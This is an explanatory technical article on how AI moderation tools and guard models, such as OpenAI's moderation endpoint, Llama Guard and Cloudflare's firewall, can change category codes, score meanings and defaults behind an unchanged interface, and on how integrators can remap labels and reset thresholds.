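# When AI safety tools change meaning behind an unchanged interface

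## What a safety interface fixes and what it leaves open

Commercial AI safety tools are the checks and written rules that companies place around language models to keep harmful content out of their products. Many are *guardrails*, software that flags, blocks or alters what goes into a model or comes out. A *guard model*, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a guardrail that is itself a language model, trained to classify content as safe or unsafe and to name the category violated. A *moderation API* is a hosted service that takes content and returns harm flags and scores. A *policy spec* is a published document on how a model should behave or what uses its maker allows. OpenAI keeps the latest version of its policy spec, the Model Spec, at one fixed web address.

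The *provider* is the organisation that makes and updates an AI safety tool, and the *integrator* is the developer whose system depends on it. The *interface* between them consists of the endpoint (the address that receives requests), field names, labels, value ranges and accepted settings. The *meaning* of an output is what the integrator can learn from it about the content. A provider can change this meaning without changing the interface, and doing so without notice or a new version name is a *silent change*. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) contrasts hosted language models with ordinary software libraries. Developers choose when to adopt a new numbered version of a library, whereas providers of hosted models update the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), safety policies and serving systems behind an endpoint that stays the same.

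### One message through a chat application

For example, a user might ask a small cooking assistant how to kill a lobster quickly. Before the question reaches the language model, the application sends it to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and requests the model `omni-moderation-latest`. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, the reply's `flagged` field is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, `categories` holds a true-or-false value for each kind of harm, and `category_scores` holds a number between 0 and 1 for each.

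People who cook often write about knives and carcasses, so the developer ignores `flagged` and uses the violence score instead. The developer has set a *threshold* of 0.8, the score at which the application acts. If the message scores 0.35, it passes and the model answers, whereas at 0.85 the application would block it and show an apology. The application can also check the model's answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since June 2026 a single generation request can return moderation results for both input and output.

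OpenAI defines a score such as 0.35 as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. This is different from confidence that the message is harmful, and even more different from confidence that it breaks a cooking app's rules. The guide advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing. The developer chose roughly 0.8 as the line between lobster questions and threats, probably after trying a few dozen messages.

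The fields also differ in reliability, even though they share the same format. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which measures how well the scores rank true cases above the rest, with 1 as perfect. Sexual content gets 0.950 and threatening harassment gets 0.637. Some of that gap may reflect how common each category was in the test data, which affects the measure. Still, an integrator has much less reason to trust the score for threatening harassment.

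### Same type, different probability

A little notation makes the problem exact. A tool *f* maps content *x* to an output *y* = *f*(*x*), here a number between 0 and 1. The integrator blocks when *y* ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold. Let *p* = P(harm | *y*), the probability that the content is harmful given the output. If blocking a harmless message costs *B*, and missing a harmful one costs *M*, then blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B* and passing has an expected cost of *pM*. Blocking is therefore justified when

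*p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

The type of *y* appears nowhere in this inequality. By Bayes' rule,

P(harm | *y*) = P(*y* | harm) P(harm) / [P(*y* | harm) P(harm) + P(*y* | harmless) P(harmless)].

An update that replaces *f* can change P(*y* | harm) and P(*y* | harmless) while *y* remains a number between 0 and 1. (P(harm) can move as well, when the users change, so a jump in blocked messages does not by itself implicate the provider.)

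In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and an application blocks every message that scores 0.8 or more. With the old model, it blocks 100 messages, 60 of them harmful, so 60% of blocks are correct. With a stricter successor, it blocks 500 messages, 90 of them harmful. It catches 50% more harmful messages, but only 18% of blocks are correct. With a more lenient successor, it blocks only 30 messages, all harmful. Every block is correct, but 70 harmful messages get through, up from 40 with the old model.

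Whether the lenient update is an improvement depends on how a customer weighs the two kinds of error. A forum that counts them equally is slightly better off, since total errors fall from 80 to 70. But if a children's service counts a missed message as ten times as bad as a wrongful block, its weighted total rises from 440 to 700. The provider usually cannot know which of these customers it is serving.

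### Why the tests still pass

A schema test checks that a response contains the expected fields with the expected types and ranges. After either update, the `violence` field still contains a number between 0 and 1, so the test passes. A unit test that feeds the application a stored response also passes, because it never calls the live model.

In *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping* (1994), Liskov and Wing addressed the general form of this problem, which is when a program can safely receive an object of one type in place of another. They argued that matching method signatures is too weak a test, because type checking captures only a small part of what makes a program correct. For example, a stack and a queue can both have a `put` method that adds an element and a `get` method that removes one. If a program puts in 1, 2 and 3 and then calls `get`, the stack returns 3 and the queue returns 1.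 A program written for one will probably go wrong with the other, even though the types match.

They proposed a stronger condition, the Subtype Requirement. If one can prove a property φ(*x*) for objects *x* of type *T*, then φ(*y*) must also hold for objects *y* of any subtype *S*. Under this condition, known as *behavioural subtyping*, a substitute must preserve what users could prove about the original. Those proofs start from the specification, so what the substitute must preserve depends on what the specification guarantees. For example, a stack is a subtype of a "bag" because the bag's specification requires `get` to remove an element, but not a particular one.

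Liskov and Wing divided the properties to preserve into invariants, which hold in every state, and history properties, which hold across a series of states. They argue that an array is not a subtype of a sequence because the user of a sequence expects it not to change over time. In the cooking app, "every score lies between 0 and 1" is an invariant and still holds after the update. "The lobster question will get the same score next month as it did today" is a history property, which nobody can check by inspecting a single response.

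The theory doesn't fit moderation tools perfectly, because OpenAI specifies so little about its scores that a model which rated every message much higher would still satisfy the specification. OpenAI also warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration. An upgrade may therefore technically satisfy the Subtype Requirement and still make the cooking app misbehave.

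Hyrum's law covers this case. Once an API has enough users, somebody will depend on every behaviour they can observe, whatever the contract promises. Titus Winters named the law after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who spent years on infrastructure changes and kept finding that the simplest library edit caused failures in some distant system. *Software Engineering at Google* illustrates the law with hash tables, which store items in no guaranteed order. Most programmers know this, but some still write code that depends on the order. Some languages now shuffle the order on purpose to discourage this, and some code uses the shuffling as an inefficient random-number generator.

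According to the book, people often call such code "hacky". That seems unfair to someone using a moderation score. A programmer who needs a fixed order can sort the items, but an integrator who needs to know how much of the content scoring above 0.8 is harmful often has no documented figure to use. A score with no dependable relation to harm would also be useless for blocking content.

Google's *Backwards compatibility*, a set of design rules for APIs, distinguishes three kinds of compatibility. Source compatibility means that old code still compiles and runs with the new client library. Wire compatibility means that old code can still exchange messages with a newer server. Semantic compatibility means that old code still receives what most reasonable developers would expect. Schema tests cover wire compatibility but miss semantic changes. Google forbids semantic changes that are likely to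 break reasonable code, but concedes that this takes judgement and that a broad reading of the rule could prevent any change. This judgement is especially hard for a classifier, because retraining typically changes nearly every score slightly.

These are the main things that can move behind a safety interface:

| What moves | What stays the same | What may change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | The code or field name | The content it covers | A Llama Guard code can name one hazard in one version and another in the next |
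| Score scale | A number from 0 to 1 | How often content at that score is harmful | The stricter and more lenient successors above |
| Defaults | A request that omits a setting | What the tool does in that case | In May 2026 OpenAI changed default prompt-cache retention from in-memory to 24 hours for organisations without zero data retention |
| Missing values | A zero, a null or an absent field | Whether the tool checked the content at all | OpenAI returns 0 for text-only categories when it receives only an image; with image support added, 0 would mean "checked, little found" |
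| Refusal behaviour | A reply in the expected format | Which requests the model declines, and how | Chishti and colleagues got empty JSON from several newer Claude models on a task where an older one filled it in |
| Policy referred to | The document's name and address | The rules in it | A code comment that cites "the Model Spec" |

### Aliases, snapshots and the case for changing things quietly

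An integrator's exposure to model changes depends partly on the model name in the request. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a new version. A *snapshot* is a dated or numbered version that the provider says will stay fixed. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists the alias `omni-moderation-latest` and a single snapshot, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, so both names should currently refer to the same model. Other aliases are updated often. OpenAI announced new versions behind `chat-latest` on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, each time recommending a different model for production use.

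A model's name doesn't always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that undated names point to the latest version. That belief was reasonable in 2025, when Anthropic told developers that its aliases moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of release. It is now a *stale assumption*, something that was true only of an earlier version but remains in code, tests or documents.

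Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights constant under a given name, but the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers around the model can change. That is a large exception for anyone concerned with safety behaviour, because the classifiers are part of the guardrail.

Providers have good reasons to change what runs behind an unchanged interface. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a small bug in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told developers "No action is required." Integrators got the fix without changing their code. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a classifier that was more accurate than the previous one, especially outside English, and developers could use it through the existing API without learning a new service.

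By comparison, developers who are forced to migrate often do so late. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that moved applications off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median one was 39 days late. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into their source code. These were mostly generative models, so the figures apply to moderation tools only by analogy. Still, a provider that released every improved classifier under a new name could expect many customers to stay on the weaker one.

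Security can make a change more urgent. Google treats a breaking change to a stable API as an extreme step but allows it for security concerns or regulatory requirements. A filter update that blocks a new way of disguising threats fits that exception rather well.

An update that is better on average can still make some results worse. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested each model in the sequence from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 public benchmark items, running each item 50 times. Even when the average score rose, results got reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the items. An integrator whose traffic resembles those items would get worse results from an update that helps other integrators.

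### Loud failures and quiet ones

When a provider retires a model, requests to it return an error and the feature stops, so somebody has a reason to investigate. A shift in a model's scores produces no error. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that regressions from model updates in general go undetected until users complain. Complaints about a moderation tool are also one-sided, because people whose harmless messages it blocks may well write in, while people whose abuse gets through will not.

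Kim also found quiet failures among the retirements, in 14 of 180 genuine migrations that human coders examined. Error handlers had turned the "model not found" error into an apologetic chat message or a null result. In one application, breed identification always returned "Golden Retriever". Another project's AI analysis had failed silently in production for weeks.

A visible error gives a maintainer something to find, but it does not guarantee a quick repair. Of the fixes that came after a shutdown, only 9% arrived within a week and 55% within three months, although some of the affected applications were probably not in active use.

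The outcome then depends on how the application handles the error. An application *fails open* if it lets content through when a check errors or returns nothing, and *fails closed* if it blocks the content. If the moderation call times out and the cooking app treats the missing score as 0, it fails open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes failing open to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration costs down, and warns that it gives administrators a false sense of security. One of its examples is a network switch that starts broadcasting traffic to every connected machine, including any eavesdropper's, when its address table overflows.

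OpenAI's Python sample fails closed, raising an error if the moderation step fails. As a result, every outage at the moderation provider also takes down the application. This is tolerable for a cooking app. But for a service that people in crisis write to, blocking a message could do more harm than letting it through, and handing it over to a human would be better than either.

Sometimes the integrator can't choose how to handle a problem because a *wrapper*, software that presents several providers' tools through one common interface, has hidden it. *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs* (2026) documents a gateway that sent requests to a different provider after errors and still returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success. A proxy switched off Gemini's safety filters without logging the change. Code that fails closed doesn't help in either case because it receives no sign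 of failure. The researchers reported 26 issues publicly, and maintainers had fixed seven by 15 October 2026.

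## Remapping category labels when the guard model changes

Meta's Llama Guard gives each kind of harm a short code such as S10, and most of the codes in version 2 refer to something else in version 3.

### How Llama Guard arrives at a code

Llama Guard is a language model, so an application queries it with a prompt. The template in Meta's *Llama Guard 2* begins with an instruction to check for unsafe content in the messages of either the "User" or the "Agent" (the chatbot). It then gives a numbered list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, list the codes of the violated categories on the second, separated by commas. For example, a message that encourages both assault and fraud should produce "unsafe" on the first line and "S1,S2" on the second.

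So S10 only means "the item numbered S10 in the prompt". The application needs its own copy of the list to turn codes into actions, and the two copies may not match. Often the developer never sees the copy in the prompt. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which hosts Llama Guard 4, publishes a sample program that passes in the question "how do I make a bomb?" and gets back "unsafe" and "S9". The program contains no category list, because the chat template that ships with the model fills it in. Changing the model name in a program like this also changes the list.

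Llama Guard can also provide a score. According to Meta's model card for version 3, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the probability of the answer's first token is used as the probability that the content is unsafe. This gives one score for the whole message but no scores for individual categories.

### The codes side by side

These are the default lists for Llama Guard and for NemoGuard, a content safety model that NVIDIA made by retraining one of Meta's Llama models:

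| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 | NemoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | Violent Crimes | Violence |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-Violent Crimes | Sexual |
| S3 | Sex Crimes | Sex-Related Crimes | Criminal Planning/Confessions |
| S4 | Child Exploitation | Child Sexual Exploitation | Guns and Illegal Weapons |
| S5 | Specialized Advice | Defamation | Controlled/Regulated Substances |
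| S6 | Privacy | Specialized Advice | Suicide and Self Harm |
| S7 | Intellectual Property | Privacy | Sexual (minor) |
| S8 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Intellectual Property | Hate/Identity Hate |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate Weapons | PII/Privacy |
| S10 | Self-Harm | Hate | Harassment |
| S11 | Sexual Content | Suicide & Self-Harm | Threat |
| S12 | (none) | Sexual Content | Profanity |
| S13 | (none) | Elections | Needs Caution |
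| S14 | (none) | Code Interpreter Abuse | Other |
| S15–S23 | (none) | (none) | Nine more, from Manipulation to Immoral/Unethical |

In version 3, Meta inserted Defamation at S5, which moved every later category down one place. As a result, seven of version 2's eleven codes now refer to different harms, though all seven are still valid. Llama Guard 4 returns S9 for the bomb question, but S9 means hate in version 2's list and a privacy violation in NemoGuard's.

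The newer Llama Guard list comes mostly from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Meta took 13 hazards from the consortium's taxonomy and added Code Interpreter Abuse for models that can run code. Meta argues that guard models are hard to compare without a shared taxonomy, because each follows its own policy and does best on test data that match that policy. A shared list would also help integrators, but only when they switch between models that use the same edition.

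NemoGuard's codes pose less risk than the table suggests. Although they appear in its prompt, NVIDIA trained the model to answer in JSON (a structured text format) with the names of the categories. For a request to plan a drug trafficking operation, the sample answer reads "Controlled/Regulated Substances, Criminal Planning/Confessions". An integrator could still misread a category by converting those names back to numbers, or by assuming that S10 means the same in a NemoGuard prompt as in a Llama Guard log. The names also depend on the list in the prompt, so a developer who edits that list has to update the code that reads the answer.

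Category names can also differ within one version. Meta's prompt guide for Llama Guard 3 lists S11 as "Self-Harm", but the model card lists it as "Suicide & Self-Harm", so code that compares the two strings finds no match. The definitions differ too. The guide counts depictions of nude adults as sexual content, while the card mentions only erotica. The card's definition of Specialized Advice (S6) also includes responses "that indicate dangerous activities or objects are safe", which the guide omits, so an integrator who reads one page and an auditor who reads the other could reasonably disagree about what S6 covers.

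### A helpline that receives the wrong messages

In this invented example, a social app for teenagers runs Llama Guard 2 on every message a user sends to its chatbot. When the guard's output contains S10, the app connects the user to a crisis helpline. When the output contains S11, the app blocks the message and displays a notice about sexual content. The app ignores the other codes and relies on the chatbot to refuse.

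The team then moves to Llama Guard 3 because it performs better on Meta's internal English test. It wrongly flags 4.0% of safe responses, compared with 8.1% for Llama Guard 2, and scores higher on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The team changes the model name but does not change the rules.

| Message | Version 2 | Version 3 | What the app now does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A racist insult | S9 | S10 | Connects the sender to the helpline |
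| A request for ways to injure oneself | S10 | S11 | Blocks it as sexual content |
| An explicit sexual story | S11 | S12 | Lets it through to the chatbot |

The app can still parse every answer because each has "unsafe" on its first line and a well-formed code on its second. The app's rules also have entries for both S10 and S11.

Monitoring might not help much. Suppose that in a typical week users send 40 hateful messages, 15 about self-harm and 100 sexual ones, and that both versions classify all of them correctly. The total flagged stays at 155 after the change. A chart of S10 rises from 15 to 40, which looks like an increase in self-harm, and S11 falls from 100 to 15, which looks like a decrease in sexual content. The helpline's staff would probably notice first, because abusive users would keep arriving. A teenager who asked about self-injury and got a notice about sexual content is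 much less likely to complain.

The design had a weakness even before the upgrade, because the developers used a category of forbidden content to detect people in distress. Meta defines self-harm in version 2 as content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" acts of intentional self-harm. A message saying that life feels pointless does none of these things, so Llama Guard could correctly answer "safe".

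### Wrappers that translate the codes

One defence is to let someone else maintain the table, for example by using Mozilla.ai's wrapper any-guardrail. According to its *Llama Guard* page, it supports the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3 and turns each code for a violated category into an entry with a name ("S10"), a description ("Hate") and a flag set to true. If the model returns a code missing from the wrapper's list, the wrapper keeps it with an empty description, so new categories still reach the integrator.

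That is a sensible choice for a new S15, and better than dropping the code. It would not help with a renumbering, because the codes that moved between versions 2 and 3 are all known codes. If somebody passed version 2's answers through version 3's table, a self-harm message would be wrongly described as "Hate". The wrapper avoids this by accepting only version 3 models. It deliberately excludes Llama Guard 4, whose codes are unchanged from version 3, because image processing needs extra software.

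A wrapper's common structure can also hide differences between tools. For Llama Guard, the wrapper's `categories` field lists only the violated categories and is empty when the content is safe. For OpenAI's endpoint, the same field lists every category, each with a score and its own flag, according to Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI Moderation* page. A developer who tests with Llama Guard might write code that treats any entry in the list as a violation. After a switch to OpenAI, that code would report violations in every message, including harmless ones. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* does warn about a related difference, which is that the wrapper's overall score is always empty for "categorical" outputs such as Llama Guard's codes.

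Translating one provider's categories into another's is riskier still. Llama Stack is an open-source framework, started by Meta, for building applications on Llama models. A contributor, slekkala1 (2025), in *feat*, added a moderation endpoint compatible with OpenAI's on 6 August 2025. A week later slekkala1 took the compatible categories out again, in Llama Stack's *chore* (2025) ("chore" is the programmers' label for routine upkeep). The deleted code contains a documented mis-mapping:

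- When Llama Guard reported child exploitation, the endpoint flagged `sexual/minors`, which is right, but also `harassment` and `harassment/threatening`.
- Specialised advice set off `self-harm/instructions`. A chatbot that gave unqualified tax advice could therefore appear to have explained how to commit suicide.
- Any hateful message counted as `hate/threatening`, whether or not it contained a threat.

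The table was probably an attempt to fit Llama Guard's categories into a format that didn't match them. Llama Guard has no general harassment category, but a check in Llama Stack rejected any response that didn't include all 13 of OpenAI's labels. Leaving `harassment` permanently false would have satisfied the check, but it would have implied to integrators that the system had looked for harassment and found none.

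The scores were also misleading. For unsafe content, the code gave 1.0 to each matching category and 0.0 to the rest. For safe content, it gave 1.0 to every category while setting every flag to false. An application that ignored the flags and blocked high scores, like the cooking assistant with its threshold of 0.8, would have blocked every safe message. The August commit removed OpenAI's labels but kept this scoring.

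The correction also created a risk, because the endpoint now returned Llama Guard's category names instead of OpenAI's. Code that required a `self-harm` key would crash noticeably. But many programmers write lookups that return false when a key is missing, and these would report no self-harm from then on. The compatible version lasted only a week, so few applications can have depended on it.

There is no known public example of the helpline app's exact mistake, which is using a table for Llama Guard 2 to decode Llama Guard 3's answers. This is only weak evidence that the mistake hasn't happened, because it produces no error message to search for and the code most likely to contain it is private.

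### Cloudflare's customers and their rules

Sometimes the codes also appear in rules that the integrator's own customers write. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, sells a firewall that inspects prompts before they reach a customer's model. Radwan and Deschamps announced its unsafe-topic detection in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, where they explain that it runs Llama Guard 3 with 13 default categories. Their sample rule logs a prompt if the field `cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories` contains "S10" (hate) or "S12" (sexual content). Customers who write such rules are using Meta's numbering, perhaps without having heard of Llama Guard.

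In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* still listed S1 to S14 as the field's values. By October, Cloudflare's reference page for the field, *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_categories*, listed six descriptive labels instead, including `SELF_HARM_AND_SUICIDE` and `SEXUAL_CONTENT`. The field has the same name and still holds an array of strings. The reference page's sample rule previously used "S2" and "S10" and now uses `NON_VIOLENT_CRIME` and `HATE_AND_DISCRIMINATION`.

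Readable names are an improvement because `SELF_HARM_AND_SUICIDE` is harder to mistake for hate speech than a numeric code is. But the reference does not explain what happens to rules written with the old codes. Cloudflare may translate them. If it doesn't, a rule that blocks "S10" remains valid but never matches anything, so it fails open.

The new categories also have different boundaries. Sexual assault and trafficking, formerly under S3, now fall under sexual content along with erotica, so a customer can no longer use this field to block assault and trafficking while only logging erotica. Defamation, privacy, intellectual property and elections have no category of their own. The definition of `HATE_AND_DISCRIMINATION` includes content that promotes dishonesty, manipulation or professional misconduct, which few people would guess from its name. A customer who simply replaced S10 with it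 might start blocking questions about how to bluff in a negotiation. Google's redefined categories for Gemini also give familiar names new definitions.

Customers of a hosted service may not control when the guard model changes. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* for AI Gateway lists Llama Guard 3 8B as the current model and warns that Cloudflare may update the model in future. In Meta's *Moderations*, the reference for a hosted endpoint based on Llama Guard, the model name is optional in the request but required in the response. Integrators using this endpoint should still send the name and compare it with the one returned.

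### Making the mapping safe

The helpline app could have avoided its mistake with fairly little code, in four steps.

1. Store the category's name and the model version with every result. The log entry should read "Llama Guard 3, S11, Suicide & Self-Harm", because a bare "S11" becomes ambiguous at the next upgrade. The app should keep one table per version that converts codes to labels of its own, such as `self_harm`, and its rules should refer only to those labels. The helpline rule then stays the same when the model changes.
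2. Supply the category list explicitly where the model allows it, as Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and NemoGuard do. The program should build the prompt's list and its own lookup table from the same data, so that editing one also changes the other. It is safest to keep the order in which Meta trained each version. Forcing version 2's numbering on version 3 might work, but Meta's pages give no results for a shuffled list.
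3. Reject unknown codes. A code that is missing from the table should raise an alert and send the message to a fallback such as human review. This would not have caught the misrouted S10 and S11 messages directly. But the first sexual message after the upgrade would have returned S12, which version 2's table lacks, and the team would have found the problem that day.
4. Before the switch, send the new model at least one known example per category and check for the expected label.

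The last step has to cover the whole list. Tests of S1 to S4 all pass and tests of S5 to S11 all fail, so a developer who tested only a violent threat could see S1 from both versions and wrongly conclude that all the codes match. The examples should be blatant, because guard models miss a lot of unsafe content. On Meta's in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe responses, averaged over the first 13 categories. Meta warns that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, so a failed test in those categories may only mean that the model missed the example, and several examples are better than one. The team can keep the same examples as a canary set, a fixed set of inputs that it sends repeatedly to detect changes in behaviour.

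### Custom categories

Since the list is part of the prompt, an integrator can write new categories into it. Two teams can then run the same version of the same model and mean different things by S1, so the log needs to record which list was used as well as which model.

The model may also fail to apply a new category. *Llama Guard 2 with custom categories not producing good outputs* describes how a user, celmore25, replaced the default list with "S1: Politics" and "S2: Competitors of JP Morgan". Llama Guard kept returning "safe" for a test conversation in which a bank's customer asked about savings rates and then whether to try Goldman Sachs.

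In the thread, Meta reported an unsafe score of 0.020 for that prompt. A longer description of S2, which forbade any mention of competitors and named Goldman Sachs among them, raised the score to 0.148. Adding a note after the conversation that Goldman Sachs is a competitor, and that the conversation therefore engages with one, raised it to 0.202. The score was still far below one half, even though the prompt now contained the correct answer. Meta explained that the model may generalise poorly to categories unlike those usual in content moderation, and suggested further training on the custom list or a lower threshold.

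The thread concerns an old model, and newer ones may well do better. NVIDIA allows for new categories in NemoGuard's prompt, and Cloudflare uses a separate classifier for custom topics. Customers can define up to 20 topics, each with a short label for use in rules and a description for the classifier. If the description is a list of names, such as "Toyota, Ford, Audi, BMW", the classifier considers only Toyota. Cloudflare recommends describing what the user wants. For example, "financial advice" also matches a remark that the finance team has finished its quarterly report, while "seeking financial advice" does not.

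Customers can also cause a silent change when they use custom topics. Firewall rules refer to a topic by its label, so a colleague can rewrite the description behind `financial-advice` without touching any rule. As in the fourth step above, whoever edits a description should rerun the examples for that topic.

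## Resetting thresholds when moderation scores change

A category's scores can change even when its code, name and definition stay the same. The cooking assistant's threshold of 0.8 suits only the model its developer tested it on. A new model might score the same lobster question at 0.6 or 0.9, and the developer would then have to reset the threshold.

### What calibration means

A moderation score ranks messages from least to most suspicious. If the score is *calibrated*, it also matches a frequency, so about 70% of the messages that score 0.7 belong to the category being scored. A model can rank well without being calibrated. If a provider halved every score, the order of the messages would stay the same, but a rule that blocks at 0.8 would no longer block anything.

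Thresholds are easy to choose when scores are calibrated, because each score is then the probability of harm. The threshold is the break-even point, *B* / (*B* + *M*), where *B* is how bad the integrator considers a wrongful block and *M* is how bad it considers a miss. An integrator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a wrongful block should block at 0.1. The same threshold should still work after an update, as long as the old and new models are both calibrated on the integrator's own traffic.

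That condition is hard to meet because calibration depends on how common the harmful content is. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores comments for toxicity. According to VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw said most users set their thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, and one of its engineers said the scores "already represent probabilities". But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

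Suppose the scores were perfectly calibrated on that balanced dataset. A comment scoring 0.7 then has odds of 7 to 3 of being toxic when toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. On a forum where 2% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 2/98:

(7/3) × (2/98) ≈ 0.048, which is a probability of about 4.5%.

By the same calculation, a comment scoring 0.9 has a 16% chance of being toxic. The engineer's statement could be correct for Jigsaw's dataset and still mislead almost every forum that relied on it.

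Improving calibration can change which messages a threshold blocks. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, reports that temperature scaling reduced calibration error for every model without changing any predicted label. The method converts each score to log-odds, divides by a constant and converts back. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it does not change. Other scores move but stay on the same side of 0.5. With a constant of 2, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.67. A provider could truthfully announce better calibration and no changed labels, and an integrator that blocks at 0.8 would still start letting through messages it used to block.

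### How OpenAI redefined its flags and scores

OpenAI has described the outputs of its moderation endpoint in at least three ways. The forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* reproduces the older documentation, and the other two descriptions are in OpenAI's 26 September 2024 announcement of its new model and in its current guide.

| | Older documentation | September 2024 | Current guide |
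|---|---|---|---|
| `flagged` is true | The content violates OpenAI's usage policies | (no new definition) | The content is potentially harmful |
| Category score | Confidence that the input violates the policy for the category; not to be read as a probability | Probability that the content violates the relevant policies | Confidence that the input contains content in the category |

The announcement also defines the score as the likelihood of content "matching the detected category". The two definitions give different results for a news report about a stabbing, which describes violence but breaks no reasonable rule. In OpenAI's current guide, an example frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. An integrator who relied on the policy definition would conclude that the frame probably breaks OpenAI's rules.

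The current wording is probably more accurate, because the endpoint flags some encyclopaedia articles, and calling these potentially harmful is less of a stretch than calling them policy violations. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages to the endpoint every week in the summer of 2025. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. The flagged pages included descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

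Still, code written under the old definition can do damage under the new one. A platform that suspends any account with three flags, assuming that each flag is a violation of OpenAI's policies, could suspend a student who is writing about a war. The old definition also remains in other people's documentation. RageAgainstThePixel's *Namespace OpenAI.Moderations*, the reference for an unofficial client library, still describes the endpoint as a tool for checking whether content complies with OpenAI's content policy.

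Integrators can't reconstruct the `flagged` value from the scores. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged an image for violence at a score of only 0.35. Another user replied that OpenAI does not publish its cut-offs and suggested that the endpoint return them with each result. Without the cut-offs, an integrator who sees more flags after an update cannot easily tell whether OpenAI changed the scores, the cut-offs or both.

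### A promise and a warning about thresholds

When OpenAI introduced the 2024 model, it told developers that calibration would make future updates easier. It wrote in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on its developer forum, that thresholds set with a previous model "should work very similarly" on later ones. The current guide omits this and includes only the warning that policies relying on the scores may need recalibration.

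The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since "should" and "may" both allow exceptions. But integrators would be wise to base their plans on the warning, because nobody has been able to test the promise. OpenAI's developer document of June 2026 still describes `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, the model that came with the promise. Until OpenAI releases a successor, there are no later scores to compare.

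The promise did not cover the switch to the 2024 model, since the older scores were not meant as probabilities. One developer replied to the forum post with the scores that the old and new models gave to a single text. Harassment rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while graphic violence fell from 0.46 to 0.18. An application that blocked harassment at 0.8 would start blocking this text, and one that blocked graphic violence at 0.4 would stop blocking it. One text isn't enough to tell which model was right, but because the two scores moved in opposite directions, an integrator could not have corrected every category by adding or subtracting the same amount.

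There is also evidence that OpenAI's endpoint is fairly stable between announced updates. Dai and colleagues found that it remained constant, whereas the refusal rates of the chat models they monitored changed over time. However, in their results, the endpoint flagged 92 pages on some dates and passed them on others. This may be because they also ran the pages through OpenAI's older text-only model and labelled those results July 2024. If so, the 92 pages would mostly reflect a known change of model.

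OpenAI's developer document also gives the area under the precision-recall curve for all 13 categories:

| Broad category | Result | Narrower category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Intent | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening | 0.711 |
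| Illicit | 0.747 | Violent | 0.725 |

Every narrower category has a lower result than the broad one it belongs to, perhaps partly because it is rarer. But the narrower categories include threats and instructions for self-harm, where missing a case can be especially serious. A single threshold for all 13 categories is therefore a poor choice, even before any update.

OpenAI obtained these results for text only, when it released the model in September 2024. They measure ranking, and the document gives no figure for calibration. An integrator who wants to know how often a violence score of 0.8 is correct still has to measure this on its own messages.

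### How Perspective's scores moved

The best measurement of a silent change in moderation scores is a study of the Perspective API. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored text that other researchers had already scored with the API, and reported the results in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. Since the text was identical, any substantial difference in scores had to come from the service.

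Their main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators had scored it with Perspective before September 2020 and counted a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023:

| | Published scores | Rescored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
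| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
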